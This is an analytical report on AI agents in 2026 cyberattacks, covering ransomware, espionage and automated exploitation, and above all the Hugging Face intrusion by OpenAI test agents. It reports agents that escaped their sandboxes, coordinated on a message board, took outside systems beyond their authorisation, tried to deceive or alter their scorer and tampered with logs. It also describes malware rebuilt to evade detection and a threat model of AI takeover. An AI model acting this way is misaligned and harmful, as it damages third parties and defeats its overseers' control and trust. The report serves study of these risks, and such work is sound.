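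Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for language models. People did not consistently request more cheating from the models than from the human agents. But when the instructions were fully dishonest, the models were far more likely to comply. Adding explicit prohibitions for the task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

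The results on human behaviour only partly apply to serious crime. Nobody in the experiments risked prison, because misreporting a die roll for a small payment is not an offence. The participants were also ordinary people, whereas gangs recruit people willing to break the law, so their human accomplices would refuse less often. Vague goals may matter more for people on the edge of crime, such as a manager who tells an agent to find out a competitor's prices and does not ask how.

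The results on machine obedience depend on the model and the software around it. AI companies now train their models much more specifically against hacking than against cheating at dice. But in Lin and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code refused to attack the university network, while ARTEMIS, using the same underlying model, never refused. A human accomplice with moral objections would be harder to persuade by rewording the request.

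Commercial AI services bring back some of the risk that accomplices pose to a criminal. A company that runs a model can keep records, close accounts and inform the victims, as Anthropic did in 2025. Hughes and colleagues note that police could also use chatbots to monitor criminals. A criminal who runs an open model privately avoids these risks too, leaving only the risk from people still needed for jobs like moving the money.

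### Attack volume up to the autumn of 2026

If agents had already ended the shortage of skilled labour, attacks should have increased sharply. Until mid-2026, the evidence for this was weak. Bengio and colleagues cited several rising figures, including an 87% annual increase in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations, but could not tell how much of the rise was due to AI. In August, THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarised new research as showing that attacks had gained speed and scale but still used mostly the same methods.

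Hughes and colleagues extended their forum search to 10 July 2026. From January, many users began writing ordinary code with Claude, but the researchers found no evidence of major disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime. Forum users often announced that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complained that they could not make money from it. The study covered only forums that anyone can join, so it offers little evidence about closed gangs or government hackers.

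By October, the people companies call after a break-in said they were swamped, in interviews for *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026). Troy Bettencourt, who leads incident response at the security company Palo Alto Networks, said demand had grown by double digits in six weeks. Investigations that one consultant could once handle now took teams of five to 20. In November, *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) described widely available tools that helped hackers attack around the clock and breach company networks within hours.

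These accounts come from a few firms that sell protection, not from a count of attacks, and AI-run intrusions were not the only cause of the extra work. One consultant said that ransomware gangs had returned from their usual summer lull. Another team spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits of flaws that AI had found in basic internet software, and many of the exploits did not work. Defenders can therefore be much busier without a matching rise in successful attacks. Still, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, so attacks probably did increase.

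### Why the rise did not come sooner

The simplest explanation is that open models took time to catch up with closed ones. No model had completed AISI's simulated company attack before April 2026, and in December 2025 AISI put open models about four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap held, open models with that ability would have arrived between August and December 2026. This fits the British agency's view that cheap open models and public hacking software were behind the autumn's attacks. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) had predicted such a change in February. It answered the objection that attackers need stealth and reliability that agents lack by arguing that criminals have often adopted unreliable tools quickly once the tools became cheap enough.

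Poor detection could not have hidden a large wave of ransomware, because victims receive a demand for money whoever carried out the attack. Espionage is easier to miss, since a successful spy may go unnoticed for years. AI's share of attacks is also hard to measure, because an agent's attack can look like a human's. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with a complete count of AI-enabled attacks, even on large financial firms.

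Difficulty collecting money probably slowed the growth of crime for profit, as the forum users' complaints suggest. It would not have slowed government spies, who have no ransom to collect. It also does not protect victims, because an attacker who never gets paid can still destroy data.

Defenders can also use agents for skilled work. An organisation that could never afford a professional test can have an agent look for weaknesses at a fraction of the price, and Lin and colleagues released ARTEMIS publicly partly for this reason. Loukides (2026) says in *The State of AI Security* that defenders already benefit from such tools but will need new policies and budgets to succeed with them.

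The 1/*h* limit applies to defenders too. If people still have to do 20% of an investigation, AI can make each investigator at most five times as productive. Even then, a tenfold increase in cases would double the workload. Attackers can also accept more mistakes than defenders. As Carlini and colleagues point out, an attacker whose agent fails once in ten attempts loses about a tenth of the income. A defender who overlooks one serious intrusion in ten may lose the whole network, so people have to check more of the defensive agents' work. In the October interviews, Samantha Lewis of the security company Armadin said that the number of people needed for defence was becoming "entirely untenable". Sabin reported that security firms were turning to AI and automation because of the workload. Bettencourt's staff were exhausted but worried that the tools meant to relieve them would take their jobs.

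## Attacks that people ordered and agents carried out, 2026

People gave the main approvals in the 2025 espionage campaign. In April 2026, Sandra Joyce of Google Threat Intelligence said mass attacks run entirely by agents were not yet commonly seen (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). Between July and November, the security companies Sysdig and Dream, and then Google, each described an attack as the first fully autonomous one of some kind. A person almost certainly ordered most of the attacks from these months, although the evidence is often indirect.

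### A ransomware attack, July

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 1 July 2026) describes what Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware attack in which a language model carried out every step. JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the operator. The agent used a known flaw to enter a server for building AI applications, collected passwords and keys there, and then moved to its real target, a separate database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and several databases, and left a ransom note.

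Sysdig inferred that an agent was at work from more than 600 pieces of code that passed through the first server. Many contained comments explaining the purpose of each step, including which databases were most worth destroying. Language models routinely write such comments, while people rarely do in code they will use only once. The agent also acted on plain-language text planted on the server, which a simple scanner would not have understood. It corrected its mistakes quickly as well. When it could not log in to an administrator account it had just created, it found the likely cause and sent 15 lines of new code in 31 seconds.

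This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that nobody was supervising it. A person could hardly have written that fix in 31 seconds, but could have approved it in two seconds. Probably nobody approved all 600 pieces one by one, but someone might have given a single approval before the encryption without leaving a trace that Sysdig could see.

Clark could not see the agent's instructions and does not know where it got the administrator's password for the database server. If the operator supplied the password, a person chose the victim and did an important part of the break-in. If the agent found the password elsewhere, it may have picked the victim itself.

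A person probably ordered the extortion, because the same contact address appeared in a second attack later in July. Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the operator returned with a purpose-built ransomware program that looked for about 180 types of file, including trained AI models, which can cost $75,000 to $500,000 each to rebuild. The program also labelled its jobs, as if the operator were keeping track of several victims. The agent was working inside an isolated part of the machine, and when it failed to download the program there, it went through six scripts in under five and a half minutes to find a way out. Clark thinks the operator had invested in reusable tools between the attacks, which suggests a person with a lasting aim.

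### Taiwan's government, August

In August, the Israeli company Dream reported a four-day attack on Taiwan in early July. Up to eight agents working in parallel mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 accounts and extracted about 2,500 personnel records, according to Egypt Independent's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). The attack also reached Taiwan's nuclear safety agency, government suppliers and at least seven energy companies.

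Dream found the evidence in an online archive of 1,395 files. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that the attackers had built their system on Hermes and OpenClaw, two agent programs that anyone can download. Dream learned much more about how the system worked from the files than it would have from the victims' records alone. But it could not rule out from the files that people had also done some of the work by hand elsewhere.

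Dream says the system decided what to do next without human intervention and looked up new techniques when its first attempts failed. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, however, called the attack a "hybrid approach" that combined conventional hacking with agents. AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) calls the attacks AI-assisted and reports that the ministry said the agencies had successfully "handled" them. Both accounts could be right if people prepared the attack and then left the agents to run it. Both sides had interests at stake, since Dream sells cybersecurity and the ministry is responsible for digital security.

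Dream did not name the attackers, though OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* refers to a Chinese-language operator. According to Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*, the system's internal messages were in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. People probably chose Taiwan's government as the target. It is less clear whether they also chose the energy companies or the agents came across them during the attack.

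### Spain, a decoy and Japan, September and October

There is little public evidence about the Spanish case. Fadilpašić (2026) reported on 17 September, in *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans before accessing files*, that an agent had scanned a company for weaknesses and then reached its files and data. An investigation was still under way and it was unclear whether a person had ordered the attack, so it is safest not to classify it either way.

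In October, Symantec described an agent that it had caught in a decoy during the summer. The decoy looked like an AI model left open to the internet. The agent's operators were looking for such models so they could use them without paying or having an AI company close their accounts. An agent has to send instructions to a model to use it, so Symantec received all of the agent's instructions.

Poireault (2026) reports in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* that the instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. They listed about 74 tools for finding targets, breaking in, stealing databases and passwords, and controlling captured machines. The agent could therefore choose its own victims, but the operators set the general goal. The decoy did not run any of the tools, so Symantec learned what the agent was supposed to do but not how well it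 performed.

Six days later, The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reported that TrendAI, the business security arm of Trend Micro, had examined three servers that attackers had left exposed. On one of them, a freely available program called CyberStrikeAI divided attacks among 44 agents, whose tasks ranged from scouting to stealing data and writing reports. In a short period, it tested for weaknesses at no fewer than 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, though it did not necessarily break into all of them.

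TrendAI inferred that the work was automated partly because each report had the same format and an index of evidence, unlike the notes a person makes while working. The operator apparently chose the agents' targets, but it is unclear whether the operator approved any of their steps.

On one of the other two servers, a person led a 24-day campaign and used a language model to speed up planning and programming. On the other, an experienced hacker had used AI only to write tools and scripts. All three attackers targeted organisations in Japan in the same year, so agents had not replaced the older ways of using AI.

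### Google's exploit_agent, November

Google also found its case on an exposed server. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) describes a system named exploit_agent that watches for security updates to widely used software. It compares the code before and after an update to infer which flaw the update fixes, then writes an attack and launches it against computers that do not yet have the update.

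The server also held stolen data, along with scripts for exploring networks and guessing passwords. One script removed the hidden access that rival attackers had left. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

Google attributed the system to Russian speakers because of comments in its code, but named no group or state. The stolen data came from French websites in media, entertainment and education, which suggests that the operator had at least chosen a country and some industries. A configuration file had instructions for the user to enter access keys there and not in a chat, so somebody had to set the system up. The odd mention of a chat may mean that a chatbot helped write the file.

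Google concluded that no person was in the loop at any stage of the intrusion. The code is strong evidence that the system could work unattended, and the stolen data show that the operation had victims. A person could also have used the other scripts on the server by hand.

| Case, month reported | Who chose the target | Who built the system | Stages run without a person | Human approvals | Result | Evidence of autonomy |
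|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig's ransomware case, July | unclear, perhaps the operator | unknown operator | scouting to destruction of data | none seen | 1,342 records encrypted, databases deleted | speed and wording of the code |
| Taiwan, August | probably the operators | Chinese-language operators, using free software | scouting, password attacks, planning of next steps | none, according to Dream | 85 accounts, about 2,500 personnel records | the attackers' own files |
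| Spanish company, September | unknown, and perhaps nobody | unknown | unclear | unknown | access to files and data | unclear |
| Symantec's agent, October | the agent, within the operators' goal | unknown operators | all, by design | none needed for up to 100,000 actions | no completed attack observed | captured instructions |
| CyberStrikeAI in Japan, October | apparently the operator | operator, using free software | scouting to reporting | unknown | tests of at least 19 organisations | uniform reports, logs |
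| exploit_agent, November | apparently the operator, in broad terms | Russian-speaking hackers | study of updates to break-in | none, according to Google | stolen data, number of victims undisclosed | code and data on the server |

### Why several attacks were the first

Sysdig claimed the first agentic ransomware. Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, believed Taiwan's case was the first disclosed fully automated attack on a government. Google wrote that attackers had used such tools to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation" for the first time. These statements could all be true. They conflict when each is reported as the first attack that AI ran from end to end, because the investigators differed on where an attack begins and ends.

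Sysdig treated the attack as starting when the agent entered the first server, and considered whether a model drove every step from there. The agent used weaknesses that had been public for at least a year. Google also counted the earlier work of finding a weakness and writing an attack for it, so an agent that relied on old weaknesses would not meet Google's standard. But calling exploit_agent's work "discovery" overstates it, since the software makers had already found and fixed the flaws. Its task was only somewhat harder than the one GPT-4 agents faced in 2024, when researchers gave them published descriptions of known flaws.

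Taiwan's ministry seems to have counted the whole operation, including anything people did by conventional means, while Dream focused on what the agents did once they were running. Symantec's agent would pass almost any of these tests if its instructions alone were enough, but it would fail a test that required a completed attack.

Another test of autonomy is whether a person chose the goal. By that test, an attack is fully autonomous only if nobody ordered it, and nobody has shown that any attack in the table happened without an order. The Spanish case is the most uncertain.

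Publication dates also make it harder to tell which attack came first. Symantec caught an attacking agent in the summer but described it in October, and Anthropic's September report covers operations by agents that began as early as December 2025. These companies also sell security products, and being first gets them more attention. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, called the Taiwan attack one of the first documented cases of its kind, which is easier to defend than calling it the first.

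### Anthropic's cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack.

In one case, apparent members of the criminal group ShinyHunters copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 corporate customers, in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all the work. The operators often gave Claude a general goal, such as getting data with a stolen password, and left the details to it, and many of them may not have understood the systems they were stealing from.

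A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used agents to look for unknown flaws in network equipment, and the research continued while its members were away. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The group targeted about 50 organisations, but its members were directly involved only in intrusions against victims in China.

These cases do not show how common such operations are, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and warns that they are not typical misuse. Guru and colleagues compared a wider sample of 832 banned accounts from March 2025 to March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that the most common use of AI, found in 67.3% of these accounts (about 560), was making hacking tools such as malware. Some of those accounts may also have run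 agents, so the remaining accounts cannot be taken as the share that did. The figure suggests that many attackers used AI much as the experienced hacker in Japan did.

Both samples leave out anyone Anthropic failed to catch and anyone who used another company's model or ran an open one privately. Attackers who want to let agents work unsupervised may prefer open models, so Anthropic's cases could understate the share of agent-run attacks elsewhere. The cases also mostly involved Anthropic's weaker models. The company found no misuse of Claude Fable or its Mythos-class models, apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities.

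### Noise, broken ransoms and old flaws

Google found that the new tools trade stealth for speed and leave obvious traces even when they succeed. Those traces matter much more to a spy who hopes to stay in a network for months than to a criminal who needs only an hour to copy a database. The agent in Sysdig's case had a similar weakness, because defenders could learn from its comments what it was trying to do.

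But noise may not be a lasting weakness. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products could detect its malware. When a product detected it, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Defenders used to slow attackers down by publishing the signs of a known tool, but this works less well when attackers can produce a new version automatically.

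The victim of the July ransomware attack could not have recovered the data even by paying, because the agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved or sent it. The payment address in the ransom note was a standard example from Bitcoin's developer documentation, but it also belongs to a real wallet with 737 transactions. Clark could not tell whether the operator controlled the wallet or the model had repeated the address from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger. The agent also wrote that it had backed up the victim's data, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup.

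After this attack, the security company ZeroFox judged that agents still wrote unreliable code and would probably produce extortion demands that did not work. Victims lose their data even when the extortion fails. Less than three weeks after Sysdig's first publication, the operator's second program also dealt with the missing key by encrypting it so that the holder of a matching private key could recover it.

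Most of the attacks relied on familiar weaknesses. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said attackers were mostly still exploiting known, unfixed problems, but much faster and on a larger scale. TrendAI wrote that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". Installing updates remains a good defence, although a system like exploit_agent leaves less time to install them.

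The attackers that investigators found may also have been unusually careless. Investigators learned about exploit_agent and CyberStrikeAI because the operators had left servers exposed, and about Symantec's agent because it entered a decoy. More careful operators would be harder to find, and their agents might make fewer mistakes.

### The roles people kept

People chose the goal in every case with enough evidence to judge, though some chose it only in broad terms. Symantec's researchers wrote that an operator could give the model a goal and let it work. That is an ordered attack even if the operator has never heard of the victims, because the operator decided that someone should be attacked.

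Operators moved their approvals from the middle of the attack to the beginning. At four to six approvals per target, as in the 2025 campaign, attacking 30 organisations would take 120 to 180 human decisions. A Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report instead kept a file for each target that set the limits of the attack and started the agents. That way, 30 targets need about 30 decisions, and exploit_agent may have needed only one for all of its targets. Fewer decisions make attacks faster, but they also give the operator fewer chances to notice that an agent has reached a hospital or a nuclear agency and call it off.

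Agents supplied most of the skill and labour during the attacks. People assembled the systems, often from free software, and kept them running. The Russian spies mainly had to adjust their agents' instructions. Even building a system was becoming quicker. CyberInsider describes a criminal in Google's third-quarter report who used several agents to build and launch a large password-theft operation in under six hours.

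In most of Anthropic's cases, people also reviewed what the agents had stolen and decided what to do with it. The ransomware operator let the agent write even the ransom note, but victims were to reply to it by email, and presumably a person meant to answer.

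## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, which nobody ordered

Of the 2026 attacks with enough evidence to judge, only the July break-in at Hugging Face happened without a person wanting anyone attacked. The AI agents that broke in were taking a hacking test at OpenAI, which meant them to attack practice targets in a closed environment. They got onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, took over parts of the production systems that serve Hugging Face's users. Hugging Face soon knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose they were. OpenAI did not realise that the agents were its own until 20 July.

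### Warnings from May to early July

OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. They could still download ordinary software from a package server inside OpenAI's research network, and many of them used the same server.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how agents began to misuse this server in the spring. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that relied on files stored on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, which made the task impossible, though OpenAI had not intended this. The agent tried to reach the files through the package server and failed, but it saved a file on the server in the process.

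On 12 May, another agent was missing a protein database. It reasoned that some other agent might have the file and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. On 26 May, agents used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and some forbidden internet access at about the same time. That month, agents also used Hugging Face accounts whose access tokens were exposed online, though OpenAI has found no link between that activity and the intrusion Hugging Face later reported.

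*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of training for a new, highly persistent research model to 11 June. The model had access to the package server and the messages that earlier agents had left there. On 26 June, agents taking the exploit-writing test ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the test did not have to stop.

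The agents carried on until late on 4 July, when their traffic overloaded the server. OpenAI then discovered the break-in, rebuilt the server, blocked the flaw and deleted the messages. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem. It resumed hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders had not grasped the significance of the messages between agents. Even after the repair, the agents still tended to look for flaws like this one and tell one another about them.

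### From the message board to Hugging Face

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. By the next day, some had reached the internet again through the rebuilt server. That evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started what became the main message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) uses the messages and the agents' written reasoning to reconstruct what followed. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

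About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release. Roughly 5%, or about 35 agents, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The public could also use that model, but the version in the test had fewer safeguards.

On 9 July, agents took control of a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as their base for the attack. The next day, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose internal information, including credentials for the production systems. Another agent reproduced the attack and shared it, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in.

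That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access to several clusters, which are groups of machines that work together. OpenAI found that the agents had run commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). About 7,700, or 44%, fell on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The true total was probably higher, because Hugging Face recovered these actions from logs on the agents' outside base. Most of the actions failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while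 OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*), but failures did little to hold the agents back, because they could immediately try another route.

The agents did little damage to customers compared with the access they had gained. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym. They also changed a private code repository and proposed merging the change, but it never reached the live product.

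At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process shut them down, but could not identify it. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, so nobody knows how far the attack would have gone if the coordinators had kept running.

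### How OpenAI found its own agents

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out an intrusion from end to end. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not know which model the agents used, but suggested that it was either a jailbroken commercial model or an open one without restrictions.

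Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack code. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run themselves. OpenAI had turned off its own filters for the test, so the attacking agents worked without them.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity around the package server. Agents running on a different internal model had found keys that earlier agents had left there, regained administrator access and spread through part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day.

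On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. The companies then compared other traces and concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) made this public on 21 July and stopped all use of the research model on 25 July. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also paused some other training.

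### Why the agents looked for a way out

OpenAI's explanation begins with tasks that the agents could not solve. The company found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. These 198 nevertheless made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Allowing for the different sizes of the two groups gives

*(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47*

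An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as one that some model had solved. This may be partly because an agent that solves its task can stop, which gives it less time to find the board.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the test's designers estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible. That is more than the 22% that no model had solved. The difference could arise because OpenAI's version of the test did not check which flaw an agent had used, so an agent could have received credit for an impossible task by using a different flaw.

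The second cause was training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If a task has no honest solution, only unintended methods can earn the reward, so training on such tasks can turn occasional reward hacking into a habit.

When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found agents that had been rewarded for cheating. One had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see, so it broke into where the library was stored and copied it. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, although the site offered no way to set one. It took administrator control of its own environment and changed the time directly. Cheating and unauthorised probing both became more common over training runs that contributed to the research model. Most of the cheating was milder, such as looking up answers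 on public websites. OpenAI points out that users often want agents to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide which ones training should punish.

Persistence gave these habits more opportunities to appear. OpenAI had trained the research model to keep working on hard problems, and in the test it gave some agents far larger budgets than customers get. The longer an agent could reason, the more likely it was to join the message board. If an agent has a chance *c* of trying a forbidden route at each step, its chance of doing so at least once in *n* steps is

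*1 − (1 − c)ⁿ*

If *c* is 0.1%, a number chosen only for illustration, the chance is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. A tendency too rare to appear in a short test can therefore be likely to appear in a long one.

The agents then shared what they had individually found. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents had also used improvised channels, and the rewards reinforced this. The July agents were working on separate tasks and had no permission to talk to one another, but they used the board to exchange credentials and attack code, divide up the work and appoint coordinators. One coordinator issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

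Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. For example, several agents near the end of their budgets submitted their work with a hidden script that would report back on how the scoring worked.

If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, which is a cautious reading of "tens of thousands", at most 6% of them found the board. Of those that did, about 58% joined the attack. Among the 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined. The board mainly attracted agents with hopeless tasks, so its messages do not explain the whole increase. But hundreds of agents changed course within hours of a single discovery. Multiplying the number of agents by each one's chance of starting an intrusion would miss this, because it treats the agents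 as independent.

### Answers to the test, or a way past the scorer

Hugging Face concluded from the agents' actions that they had broken in to steal the test solutions. OpenAI's report also describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, reached a different conclusion about the agents' main motive.

Within hours of starting the message board, the agents worked out how to generate the flag each task required, so they no longer needed to steal it. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check whether they had used the assigned flaw. Their largest projects were attempts to deceive or change this scorer, and they hoped that data at Hugging Face would reveal how it worked.

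The investigators had AI models classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the hour when most agents were joining. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
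| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When required to choose one main reason for each agent, the classifier chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap, since a record of a successful attempt could also show how the scorer had judged it. Still, their account explains why agents that could already produce the answers kept attacking, which the simpler account does not. Hugging Face had seen what the agents took but not their reasoning, so its conclusion was sensible given the evidence it had.

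The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions would stop an agent that only wants to copy them, but an agent that expects a check on its methods has a reason to attack the check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. It graded only the flag, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had generated, without breaking into Hugging Face.

Agents also tampered with some records of their own actions. The investigators examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found traces of tampering in at least 96, all from small tests. The agents' reasoning was almost always about fooling the automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare, weak signs of attempts to deceive people.

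The transcripts contradict Forlini's suggestion in July that the models might not have considered their actions cheating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Others questioned whether the attack was ethical, and at least one refused to take part, but such doubts seldom changed what agents did. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none of these agents did so. The agents showed some restraint about damage. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Forlini that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they asked it only to simulate the result.

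### What the investigators could check

Two of the three investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. They questioned nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated from this that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

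OpenAI chose the period the investigators examined, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. Almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigators therefore could not confirm OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and June, and they did not assess its safeguards or its response. They also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they write that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They admit that their worry that companies might stop inviting outside investigators influenced some of their drafting choices, but they stand by their findings.

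The amount of material was a more serious problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One did not make clear that an attempt to alter Hugging Face's code was malicious. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but could not rule it out. The number of messages on the board is therefore much more reliable than any figure for what the agents were trying to achieve.

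In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) compared the two August reports and pointed out that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents, though Wijk and colleagues describe some of them. They report that OpenAI told the agents to use only the assigned flaw and warned them that any other approach would fail. The exact wording might still show whether OpenAI had encouraged persistence, but nothing in the investigators' evidence suggests that OpenAI told the agents to attack an outside company.

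### An outlier, a warning or a failure of containment

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents coincided. It also stresses that its customers use models in a different setting. In preliminary experiments after the incident, its products' instructions and surrounding software reduced models' tendency to attack systems outside the test, in some cases more than 100-fold. A second model that reviews risky actions in those products would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each record OpenAI tested it on.

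These results are encouraging, but even a large reduction can leave many attempted attacks when many agents are running. In OpenAI's later test on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted attacks in 56% of runs. If the safeguards cut that rate by a factor of 100, about 56 out of 10,000 such runs would still include an attempt. OpenAI has not said that the two measurements can be combined in this way, and few customers set tasks like these. The more basic problem is that the attack came from a research environment where the safeguards were switched off, so they would not have helped Hugging Face.

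Events in May and July also make the word "outlier" hard to accept. Impossible tasks had appeared in training by mistake at least twice in May, and neither case involved hacking. Agents created a message board in May and built another within two days of the tests resuming in July. On 19 July, agents based on a different model took over the package server again. The combination may have been unusual for the industry, but its parts kept recurring at OpenAI. The best evidence for the company's view is that GPT-6 Astra attempted no such attacks in the later test, which suggests that training can greatly reduce the behaviour.

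Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, speaking in a personal capacity, gave a much more alarming interpretation. Cotra had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and gone looking for answers. Instead, more than a thousand had worked together on projects that outlasted the individual agents. Six months earlier, the typical known reward hack was a single agent altering a test so its own code would pass. Compared with that, the incident felt to Cotra more than halfway to an AI takeover.

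The argument depends on another jump of similar size. Cotra expects that within about six months agents will be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. Such a group could weaken the company's monitoring and draw in newer models, and it would gain influence as the company handed more work to AI. Cotra considers the incident a major warning and fears it may be the last clear one, because later agents could hide better and companies could play down what they find.

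The evidence supports Cotra on scale and cooperation. It gives less support for the step to a takeover, because these agents were trying to pass a test and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra accepts this but replies that they could easily have hidden more if they had been trying to fool human investigators. "Halfway" can't be measured, so the word expresses how surprised a well-informed person was. The underlying point is still sound, because a company that took a week to notice these agents would have had more trouble noticing ones that tried harder to hide.

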